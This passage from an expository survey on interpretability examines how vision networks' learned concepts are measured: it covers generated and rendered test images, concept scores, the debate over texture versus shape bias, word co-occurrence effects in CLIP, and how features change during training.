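The original photographs contained only the first and last combinations, which differ by 94 points. With all four, the researcher can divide this difference between shape and colour. Changing a lorry into a fire engine adds 66 points if the vehicle is red and 58 if it is white, or 62 on average. Changing white to red adds 36 points for fire engines and 28 for lorries, or 32 on average. The network responds to both properties, but about twice as strongly to shape. (Other tests put the cues in conflict within one object, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin.)

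Generated images are a useful test only if they match their prompts, and a generator seems most likely to fail on unusual combinations. The fire engines in its own training pictures are also mostly red. Suppose that 20 of the 50 "white" fire engines come out red. A network that recognises fire engines only by their red colour will label those 20 correctly and score 40% instead of 0%, which makes it look better than it is. To catch these errors, judges have to check the colour as well as whether the picture shows a fire engine.

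A more automatic approach is to generate pairs of images that differ in one concept. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, trained a generator to turn a vision model's internal activity back into a picture. They moved the activity up or down along the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature and generated a picture from each version. They then used GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, to name the feature. To test the name, they had GPT-4.1 predict from it which other images would activate the feature, and scored the predictions by $F_1$.

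On computer-rendered faces, names based on generated pairs scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when the contrasting images were chosen at random from the dataset. Generated pairs did worse than random images on microscope images of tissue (60.5% against 68.4%) and on satellite images (65.2% against 69.6%). Meissen and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the concept. A generator can remove the glasses from a face and leave the rest alone, but it isn't clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. The result on faces reversed when another model, Qwen3-VL, proposed the names, with random images scoring 66.9% and generated pairs 64.7%.

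### Testing the description of a single unit

Network Dissection can describe a unit only with concepts from its labelled dataset. Newer methods describe units in free text, and there may be no labelled photographs to check those descriptions against. *CoSy* (2024), by Kopf and colleagues, checks a description by generating images from it. If "polka dots" is a good description of a unit, generated images of polka dots should activate the unit more strongly than a control set of ordinary photographs.

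One of its scores is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph, with ties counting as half. Suppose three generated images give activations of 5, 3 and 2, and three control photographs give 4, 1 and 1. The generated image has the higher activation in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A unit that responds the same way to both sets would score about 0.5.

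However, one set consists of generated images and the other of photographs, so they differ in more than the concept. A unit that responds to the smooth surfaces or strong colours of generated images could score well for "polka dots" and for almost any other description. Generated images of unrelated concepts would be a useful second control. If the AUC is 0.9 against photographs but only 0.55 against other generated images, most of the apparent match is due to something other than dots.

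A description can also get a high AUC even though it is too narrow. A unit that responds to every dog will respond more to beagles than to random photographs, so "beagle" gets a high score. Generated images of poodles would reveal the mistake, because the unit would respond to them too.

*LINE* (2026), which presents a method for describing units with the help of a language model, still uses this test as a benchmark. The method also generates images of candidate concepts. If the method and the test use the same generator, a peculiarity in how it draws a concept could help a wrong description get chosen and then pass the test.

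### Why a miss is ambiguous

An early experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether the generator or the classifier caused a miss. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, generated ten pictures for each of 26,204 nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. He ran an ImageNet classifier on the pictures for the 861 nouns that were also ImageNet classes. The classifier correctly classified 88.55% of ImageNet photographs, but recognised an average of only 4.16 of the ten generated pictures per class. It recognised all ten for 14% of the classes and none for 27%.

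Stöckl was testing the generator, so he used the classifier to check its pictures. If a researcher were testing the classifier instead, the pictures would be the standard and the same 41.6% would look like a poor concept score, and the number alone can't show which reading is right.

The pictures themselves help more. On average, the classifier recognised 7.18 out of ten pictures for each building class but 2.72 for each animal class. It recognised none for 162 of the 376 animal classes. Stöckl looked at the pictures for "leafhopper" and "black-footed ferret" and concluded that the generator had drawn them badly. But the animal classes were more specific than average, which may have made them harder to recognise even in good pictures.

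The prompts may also have caused some misses. Stöckl used WordNet's definitions, so the prompt for "dog" called it a member of the genus Canis that was probably descended from the wolf, which could have led the generator to draw a wolf. A safety filter also replaced 1.76% of all the pictures in the dataset with black squares, and any of these in the test would have counted as misses. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the figures are a poor guide to current generators, but a miss can still have any of these causes.

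A hit can also mislead. Some classifiers recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it, and a generator trained on similar photographs may include an angler whenever the prompt names the fish. The classifier will then recognise the picture, and the judges will agree that it shows the right fish. Detecting the shortcut requires generated images of the fish without the angler and of the angler without the fish.

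### Easy, medium and hard pictures

The score depends on how difficult the images are, even when every image is correct. In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025), Huang, Ojha and colleagues deliberately varied difficulty. They chose 100 ImageNet classes and ten attributes, such as lighting, viewpoint and how much of the object is hidden. GPT-4 wrote descriptions at three levels of difficulty, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew them. For example, an easy image of a golden retriever shows the whole dog, while a hard one shows only its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves. The dataset has 12 images per level for each class and attribute, for a total of 36,000 images, or 12,000 triplets of an easy, a medium and a hard image.

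A classifier can be right or wrong about each image in a triplet, so there are eight possible patterns. Four of them fit the rule that a classifier should get a harder image right only if it gets the easier ones right: all three right, only the hard one wrong, only the easy one right, and all three wrong. Huang and colleagues tested 12 classifiers, and each followed the rule in at least 84.2% of triplets. They take this as a sign that the classifiers learn concepts in a structured way.

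The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy that falls with difficulty produces many such triplets by itself. Take a classifier that is right about 90% of easy images, 70% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, and suppose that its errors within a triplet are unrelated. The four patterns then have these probabilities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{all right:}\quad & 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.252 \\
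\text{only hard wrong:}\quad & 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.378 \\
\text{only easy right:}\quad & 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.162 \\
\text{all wrong:}\quad & 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.018
\end{aligned}$$

They add up to 81%. One could find the right baseline for a real classifier by shuffling the triplets, so that an easy retriever goes with a medium carousel and a hard teapot, and counting again.

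The results for single attributes bear more directly on concept scores. Huang and colleagues gave each correct answer one, two or four points, depending on difficulty. One classifier, ConvNeXt, scored 86.7 on the images that varied an object's position but 40.8 on those that varied its size, with the same 100 classes in both sets. A single score for "dog" therefore means little without a description of the dogs in the test images.

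The difficulty labels seem reasonable. Ten people compared pairs drawn from 900 of the images, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.88 with the intended levels. But the generator's mistakes could lower or raise a classifier's score. When the prompt asked for an African hunting dog, DALL-E 3 often drew another breed, and a classifier that recognised that breed was marked wrong. When the prompt asked for a carousel almost entirely hidden behind a tent, it might draw the two side by side, which made a supposedly hard image easy. Huang and colleagues removed some of these images by hand.

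### How closely do generated images match photographs?

Astolfi and colleagues compared generated images with photographs for 41 concepts, including textures such as "striped", materials such as "leather" and objects such as "pen". They collected 3,860 photographs in total. Three generators, Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, each made 200 images per concept from a prompt without example photographs ("zero-shot" generation). The researchers ran both sets of images through four classifiers trained on ImageNet.

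The first comparison was between a concept activation vector computed from photographs and one computed from generated images. Their average cosine similarity was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two collections of photographs can also give very different vectors, so part of the difference may not be due to the use of generated images.

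The averages also hide large differences between concepts. For "cloister", the supplement to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* gives similarities of 0.89 with Stable Diffusion and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. For "fin", no generator exceeded 0.32. A generator that does well on a few concepts may therefore do much worse on others.

The second comparison measured variety. Astolfi and colleagues drew two separate subsets from the images of a concept and compared their vectors. At every subset size, the vectors from generated images were more alike than those from photographs, so the generated sets were less varied. The vision model CLIP gave the same result. The average similarity among images of one concept was 0.74 for photographs and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated images. The similarity between photographs and generated images was 0.67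 to 0.71, only a little lower than among the photographs. The generated images resembled the photographs fairly well but covered a narrower range, so 200 generated images of a pen contain less information than their number suggests.

In the third comparison, Astolfi and colleagues tested whether the choice of images would change a researcher's conclusions. They used a variant of TCAV that measures how much a concept contributes to a class score, not just whether the contribution is positive. On average, the importance of a concept differed by about 0.04 between photographs and generated images. That is large relative to the average importance in their tables, which is only about 0.07 with photographs. The errors also tend to go in the same direction. With images from Stable Diffusion, 34 of the 41 concepts looked less important than with photographs.

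For the tench, a freshwater fish, generated images reversed the ranking of two concepts that Astolfi and colleagues tested, "fin" and "grandfather". They presumably included "grandfather" because anglers appear in the photographs. With real example images, "fin" had an importance of 0.055 and "grandfather" 0.036. With each of the three generators, "fin" fell to 0.006 or less and "grandfather" to between 0.013 and 0.023. The scores varied a lot between classifiers and layers, so neither order is certain.

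In the fourth comparison, GPT-Image-1 edited the concept out of the class photographs, for example by removing the grass around a golf ball. The importance of the concept fell by an average of 0.031 when the vector came from photographs and by 0.013 to 0.016 when it came from generated images. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks, because the importances based on generated images were mostly lower to begin with and had less room to fall. (Editing a picture can also test whether a network relies on a concept, which is a separate question.)

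### Working through a score of 60%

Suppose that a classifier recognises a concept in 98% of the training images that show it, 90% of held-out photographs and 60% of 100 generated images. Taken at face value, the last figure suggests that the classifier learned something that applies only to familiar kinds of photograph. People then look at the generated images and judge that 70 of them show the concept. All 60 hits are among these 70:

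| | Classifier finds the concept | Classifier doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shows the concept | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Image doesn't show it | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The 30 bad images can't count against the classifier, so the corrected score is 60/70, or 86%. The drop from held-out photographs to generated images shrinks from 30 points to about 4. With only 70 valid images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 92%, so there may be no drop.

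The judges' errors carry over into the corrected score. If five of the 30 images they rejected did show the concept, the score should be 60/75, or 80%. If five of the ten misses did not show it, the score should be 60/65, or 92%. The judges should not see the classifier's answers, because someone who knows that the classifier missed an image may look harder for something wrong with it. It would also help to mix held-out photographs into the set, since some of those may not show the concept clearly either.

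If a larger sample still leaves the classifier a few points below 90%, there are several possible reasons, and each suggests a different check:

| Possible reason for the remaining drop | Check |
|---|---|
| Generated images have an unfamiliar style | Have the generator reproduce held-out photographs closely, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the originals and the copies |
| The generated objects are smaller, partly hidden or at odd angles | Match the two sets for size, visibility and viewpoint |
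| One generator draws the concept oddly | Repeat the test with a second generator |
| The classifier relies on a background that the new images lack | Generate the concept on both its usual background and others |

A corrected score of 86% can also be too high. The judges may have kept mostly clear, simple pictures, while the held-out photographs include some difficult ones. The generator may also have supplied the usual background each time, so that the classifier could respond to the background instead of the concept. Researchers can test for this second problem by generating the background without the concept. If the classifier finds a horse in 40 of 100 empty pastures, then finding one in a pasture that has a horse is weak evidence that it has learned "horse". The 30 rejected images in the example produced no false alarms, but this is encouraging only if they kept the usual background.

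### Renders with exact labels

A 3D renderer avoids much of this checking because it draws a scene from a list of objects and positions. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used the graphics program Blender to make PseudoKitchens, a set of 12,000 realistic kitchen scenes. Each scene contains the ingredients of one of ten recipes, and a model has to name the recipe. A program varies the camera, the lighting and the arrangement, then records exactly which pixels belong to each ingredient. If a saucepan hides the onion, the record shows that no onion is visible.

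Hill and colleagues also saved everything needed to recreate each scene. A researcher could render the same kitchen without the onion and without changing the lighting, the camera or any other object. A text-to-image model prompted with "the same kitchen without the onion" might also move the table.

Even with exact labels, concepts can still occur together. In PseudoKitchens, mince and chillies appear in only one recipe, which always includes both. Except in scenes where one of them is hidden, a probe for "mince" could be detecting chillies, just as a probe for "fire engine" could be detecting red. Rice never appears without garlic. All the scenes also use one of five kitchen layouts, so a high score on the test images doesn't show that a model would work on a sixth kitchen or on a photograph. These limits matter less for Hill and colleagues' purpose, which was to train and test their own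 concept-based models. Someone scoring an existing classifier could use the same software to render the mince alone, but finding and arranging 3D models takes more work than writing a prompt, and is hardest for concepts with no fixed shape, such as "wrinkled".

### Different networks on the same images

Generated images with known contents also let researchers compare networks fairly. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained vision networks, or backbones. A program, rather than a text-to-image model, made the images by placing abstract patterns at random positions and sizes on a tiled background. The 16 patterns, or concepts, had invented names such as "Alorn" and "Vornex". Each image belonged to one of three classes, depending on logical rules about which concepts were present and absent.

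For each backbone, Mirhaji and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the class and linear probes to predict the concepts. The probes' average accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 95.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Six of the 12 backbones show the spread:

| Backbone and pretraining | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, large version of ImageNet | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, with labels in a final stage | 99.3% | 93.3% |
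| ViT-B/16, DINO method | 99.7% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 39.0% | 79.9% |
| ViT-B/16, masked-image method | 97.7% | 79.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, without labels | 94.7% | 56.9% |

The images and the number of training examples were the same for every backbone, so they can't explain the differences by themselves. The two versions of ConvNeXt V2-L have the same design but differ in how they were pretrained. Mirhaji and colleagues used only one random seed, but a 36-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

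It is less clear what the scores measure. No backbone had been trained on images of an "Alorn", so the probes tested how easily a linear classifier could learn a new pattern from the backbone's activity. The scores therefore depend on the number of examples as well as on the network. For the ResNet-50, concept accuracy rose from 71.3% with 100 positive and 100 negative examples per concept to 79.9% with 500 of each.

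In the last row of the table, the classifier was right about 94.7% of images even though the probes could barely detect the concepts. This is puzzling because the class depends entirely on the concepts. Perhaps the activity did contain the patterns, and the class predictor detected them because it had 15,000 training images while each probe had 1,000. Or perhaps something in the backgrounds revealed the class, which Mirhaji and colleagues did not rule out. Rendering every class on the same backgrounds and giving the probes more examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

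Mirhaji and colleagues also tested the backbones on photographs of bees, with concepts such as "fuzzy body". Among the four backbones they highlight, concept accuracy was 97.7% for Swin-B, 96.4% for the ConvNeXt with labels, 96.2% for the DINO network and 85.5% for the ResNet-50. This is the same order as on the abstract patterns, although the ConvNeXt and DINO networks are almost tied, and a few of the bee test images had also been in the probes' training set. The ResNet-50 came well behind the other three on both kinds of image, which suggests that scores on the artificial patterns reflect more than the peculiarities of those patterns.

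## Does a network learn every concept its training data contain?

A network does not necessarily learn every concept in its training data, so researchers need to probe it to find out what it has learned. A list of what the training pictures show would be hard to make and a poor guide to the network. Training can weaken even a feature that predicts every label perfectly, and a network can still encode a concept after researchers remove the pictures that seemed most important for learning it.

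### Listing what a dataset contains

Class labels are the cheapest way to list the concepts in a dataset, but they usually name one thing per picture. ImageNet's label for a photograph of a turtle on a beach is "leatherback turtle", which omits the beach. People can add labels for beaches, colours and body parts, but this costs too much for millions of images. Captioning models are cheaper, but their captions vary in wording and detail. One caption may mention sand, another a beach, and a third only a turtle.

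*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's activity for ImageNet photographs and uses GPT-4o to name the SAE's features. A feature's average activity across the photographs in a class indicates how common and how prominent the concept is in that class.

ConceptScope also separates the concepts that define a class from those that only accompany it. To test a turtle's shell, it hides the shell in each photograph and measures how well CLIP still matches the picture to the name of the class. It then hides everything except the shell and measures the match again. The score is the average of two ratios:

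$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{match for whole picture}}{\text{match without the concept}} + \frac{\text{match for the concept alone}}{\text{match for whole picture}}\right)$$

Suppose the match is 0.30 for the whole picture, 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 for the shell alone. The shell's score is the average of 0.30/0.20 and 0.27/0.30, which is 1.2. If the match is 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 for the beach alone, the beach scores about 0.82. Concepts with unusually high scores are called "targets" and the rest "context". A context concept that is also unusually active in the class is called a "bias". The beach is a bias for leatherback turtles, since about 75% of their ImageNet photographs show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

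This inventory depends on CLIP at every step. If CLIP doesn't encode a property, or the SAE fails to separate it, the list will omit that property however many photographs show it. The threshold for a bias is relative to the other context concepts in the class, so nearly every class will have some biases. The turtle figures don't show whether a classifier trained on these photographs relies on the beach.

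### When two features predict the same label

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created a controlled version of the fire-engine problem. They made 100,000 images of simple objects, using every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and chose training images from these. In one experiment, each shape in the training set had its own colour, so colour and shape predicted the label equally well. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 classifiers, then measured how accurately linear probes could read each feature from the networks' activity.

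In AlexNet, the probes could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. In two of the three layers tested, they read shape less accurately than they had before training, when the network's weights were random. Training had partly erased shape from those layers, even though shape predicted every label. When shape was paired with texture instead, the probes read shape more accurately than texture, and in one layer they read texture less accurately than before training. The same features were easier to read in ResNet-50. In each pair, the feature that probes read better after training was the one they could already read more easily before it.

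Hermann and Lampinen also made training sets in which one feature determined the label and another matched it only some of the time. Training generally left the less reliable feature as readable as before or made it less readable. That feature became slightly more readable only when it matched the label 90% of the time.

A network may even rely more on the less predictive of two features if that feature is easier to compute. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with strings of ones and zeros instead of pictures. The harder feature required combining several inputs and predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When the easier feature did so 80% of the time, the network still relied more on it. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could read the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. A successful probe is therefore better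 evidence of learning for a hard concept than for an easy one.

These experiments used small training sets (4,900 images for the paired features), and real photographs rarely contain two features that always occur together. Still, the experiments show that training does not always strengthen a concept in the network, even when the concept is useful and present in every training image.

Even when a network learns two features equally well, one may explain more of the variation in its activity than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features at once and measured how much of the variation in a layer's activity each feature explained. In a small network that reported an easy and a hard feature without errors, the easy one explained far more.

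Suppose, for example, that the easy feature moves a layer's activity 3 units either way along one direction, and the hard feature moves it 1 unit either way along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the variation. A linear probe could still detect both features perfectly, but an SAE could leave out the hard feature and reconstruct 90% of the variation.

When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less of the variation in the network's activity than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of that difference comes from frequency alone. A yes-or-no feature present in a share $p$ of examples has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for 50% and 0.09 for 10%, so the rarer feature would explain less even if it changed the activity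 by the same amount.

The amount of variation a feature explains depends on the network's design and the task as well as on the images. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour explained the most variation in plain convolutional networks, but shape did in ResNets, which have extra connections that let activity skip layers. Both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In a different task, with three objects per picture, colour and texture explained more variation than shape in both kinds.

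It is also a poor measure of importance. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted a small network's activity along the direction for the hard feature, its answers about that feature flipped, and this took a much smaller shift than flipping its answers about the easy feature.

### Texture or shape?

A photograph of a cat contains both the cat's outline and the texture of its fur. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters, were long thought to recognise objects mainly by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four CNNs trained on ImageNet. They then calculated the "shape bias", which ignores answers that match neither cue:

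$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}$$

People scored 95.9%, while a ResNet-50 scored 22.1% and the other three CNNs between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The training photographs contained many shapes, but a network can do well on ImageNet without using them much. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that could respond only to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show most outlines. The correct label was among their top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

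Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the shapes but made the textures useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. The network's architecture was the same and the shapes were largely unchanged, so the difference in shape bias came mainly from how well the textures predicted the label.

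Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that CNNs have an inherent texture bias. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict pictures also includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it has an advantage because it covers the background as well as the object. They also note that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

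Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shapes such as parts of objects. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

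| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but nearly three quarters when local shapes were disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. The version with modern training was much less affected, so the network's design doesn't determine how much it relies on local shape.

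Both sets of results could be true of the same network. Suppose a network gives each label 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, then picks the label with the most points. For a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network follows texture whenever the two conflict. If someone removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points, and the network still picks it. The network has a shape bias of zero but loses no accuracy without texture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between preferring a cue when cues disagree and relying on it in ordinary images.

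Jiang and colleagues also see a problem with comparing the accuracy losses. Shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does. They estimate the damage with simple image measurements that don't come from a neural network. In a space built from these measurements, they calculate $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, before and after the change:

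$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If the ratio falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. This suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

But Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with warping, which may explain much of the reversal. Even when they applied each change at one fixed setting, without matching the damage, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Their scale is also weak because they built its space, with up to 512 dimensions, from the same 800 photographs on which they measured the original separation. Some of that separation may be accidental, like the perfect scores of linear probes on their own training photographs. Blurring also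 softens outlines as well as removing texture.

The conflict pictures have problems beyond those that Burgert and colleagues identified. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when CNNs could choose from all their labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures. Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show such low accuracy. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

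Kim, Lee and colleagues made separate test images for shape and texture, using ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The 0.49 depends partly on the choice of categories, since easier textures or harder shapes would raise it.

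A CNN can encode shape and still answer according to texture when the two conflict, so these results don't show that CNNs fail to encode shape. Hermann and Lampinen cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann and Kornblith, 2019) as finding that it was easier to read shape than texture from the convolutional layers of a CNN trained on ImageNet.

The training data also affect which cues a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained some ResNet-50s on medical images and others on aerial and satellite images. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, the medical networks generally depended more on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks more on texture. This makes sense, because colour can help with diagnosis, and fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

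### Concepts that image generators leave out

Image generators offer another way to compare a dataset with what a network learned from it. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection gathered from the web. Four generators trained on that collection each drew a new picture from every caption. The researchers then used an SAE with 32,000 features, trained on the activity of the vision model DINOv2, to compare the generated pictures with the originals. The score for a feature is

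$$\delta = \sigma(\text{mean activity in generated images} - \text{mean activity in real images})$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal activity gives 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Concepts rare in the real images tended to show larger mismatches, so the training data probably explain part of the pattern.

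The training data don't fully explain which concepts a generator learns, because the four generators missed different ones. Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three drew. The scores of the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but the older version's scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. If the data alone determined which concepts a generator learned, the scores should have been more alike.

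However, a generator's failure to draw something is weak evidence that it didn't learn the concept. The caption may not have mentioned the bird feeder in the original picture. DINOv2 may respond less to generated bird feeders because they look slightly unnatural. The comparison will also miss any concept that DINOv2 encodes poorly. The results are more useful as a warning to anyone testing a classifier on generated images.

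### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

A network can recognise a concept well in some pictures and worse in others, depending on what else they show. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied this in CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. They counted how often pairs of words appeared together in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images used to train the version of CLIP that they tested. Common words form many pairs by chance, so they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

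$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a caption contains both words, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities that it contains each word. Suppose that out of a million captions, 1,000 mention a broom and 10,000 mention a kitchen. Chance alone would produce about 10 captions with both. If there are 100, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3, using natural logarithms. If there is only one, the PMI is about −2.3, even though the captions mention a broom just as often.

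Qu and Xie then built GenPairs, a set of 200,000 generated images. Each shows an object from one of ImageNet's classes together with something else, and the pairs range from very common in the captions to absent from them. CLIP had to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy rose with PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation is presumably between averages for groups of images, because CLIP is either right or wrong about a single image, and a 14-point gap is too small for PMI to predict individual results so closely.

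The image generator could have caused some of this gap by drawing unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie therefore ran another test with real ImageNet photographs, in which the generator couldn't have misdrawn the main object, and pasted a small picture of a second object at a random position in each. The correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. This is good evidence that CLIP itself has trouble with unusual pairs, although the pasted pictures look artificial and sometimes cover part of the main object.

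Using a larger network barely reduced the gap on GenPairs, which was 14.8 points for the smallest version of CLIP and 13.4 for the largest. Further training on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on new photographs of this kind to 1 point, but made little difference on GenPairs. The network had apparently adapted to pasted objects without getting better at unusual combinations in general.

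A dataset can therefore contain thousands of brooms, and a network trained on it may still not recognise a broom in every setting. But CLIP can sometimes handle new combinations of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on objects that never occurred together in its pretraining data, and found that the frequency of the individual objects predicted how well it performed.

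### Which training images does a concept depend on?

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tried to trace two concepts in ResNet-18 classifiers back to the training images from which the classifiers learned them. The classifiers were trained on a tenth of ImageNet. One concept was "snakes", which covers 17 ImageNet classes. The other was a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

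The researchers fitted a linear probe for each of the two concepts and used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each training image had influenced the probe's predictions. Then they removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, trained new classifiers on the rest, and fitted new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even without the top 10,000 images.

This is striking for snakes because the classifiers' training set contained only about 2,200 snake photographs, so the 10,000 removed images could have included all of them. Konz and colleagues conclude that learning a concept doesn't depend on a few special examples. The network might learn to detect scales, curves and patterned skin from other animals and objects, which would be enough for a probe to pick out snakes.

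Less interesting explanations are also possible. TRAK may have ranked the images badly, so that the removed ones mattered little. The new probes were also trained on the same images as before, including any snake photographs removed from the classifiers' training set, so they could learn to recognize snakes even if the classifiers had not. The test set for boundaries had only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. A more direct test would remove every snake photograph from the classifiers' training set, whatever its rank, and compare the result with that of removing an equal number of other photographs.

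### Following features through training

A network's features change during training even though the dataset stays the same, which is the clearest sign that the dataset's contents don't determine what the network encodes. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) followed a small 12-layer vision transformer over 300 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet dataset. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and combines information from all of them.

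Järve and colleagues trained separate SAEs on different layers at many points during the network's training. To find the same feature at another point or in another layer, they looked for one whose activity ranked the test images in a similar order. They also applied the original SAE directly to the other layer's activity, and used whichever method gave the better match.

They called a feature class-specific if its activity for one ImageNet class was more than twice that for any other. If it responded mainly to a few closely related classes, they called it a superclass feature. Both kinds became more common:

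| Epoch | Features examined | Class-specific | Superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) | 0 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) | 22 (2%) |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) | 35 (3%) |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) | 42 (3%) |

The photographs contained the same dogs and snakes at epoch 1 as at epoch 300, so an inventory of the data would not have changed. But the counts are an imperfect record of what the network encoded, because each SAE had only 960 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and couldn't have had a separate feature for every class.

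Features also moved between layers, mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers. In the parts of the network with the most movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Features in deeper layers settled sooner. A second network, trained on ten broad classes, showed a broadly similar pattern. However, Järve and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and an SAE can miss a feature that is still present. If a feature for "dog" moves from layer 8 to layer 6 during training, its score in layer 8 may fall even though the network still encodes dogs.

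## Would an untrained network get the same score?

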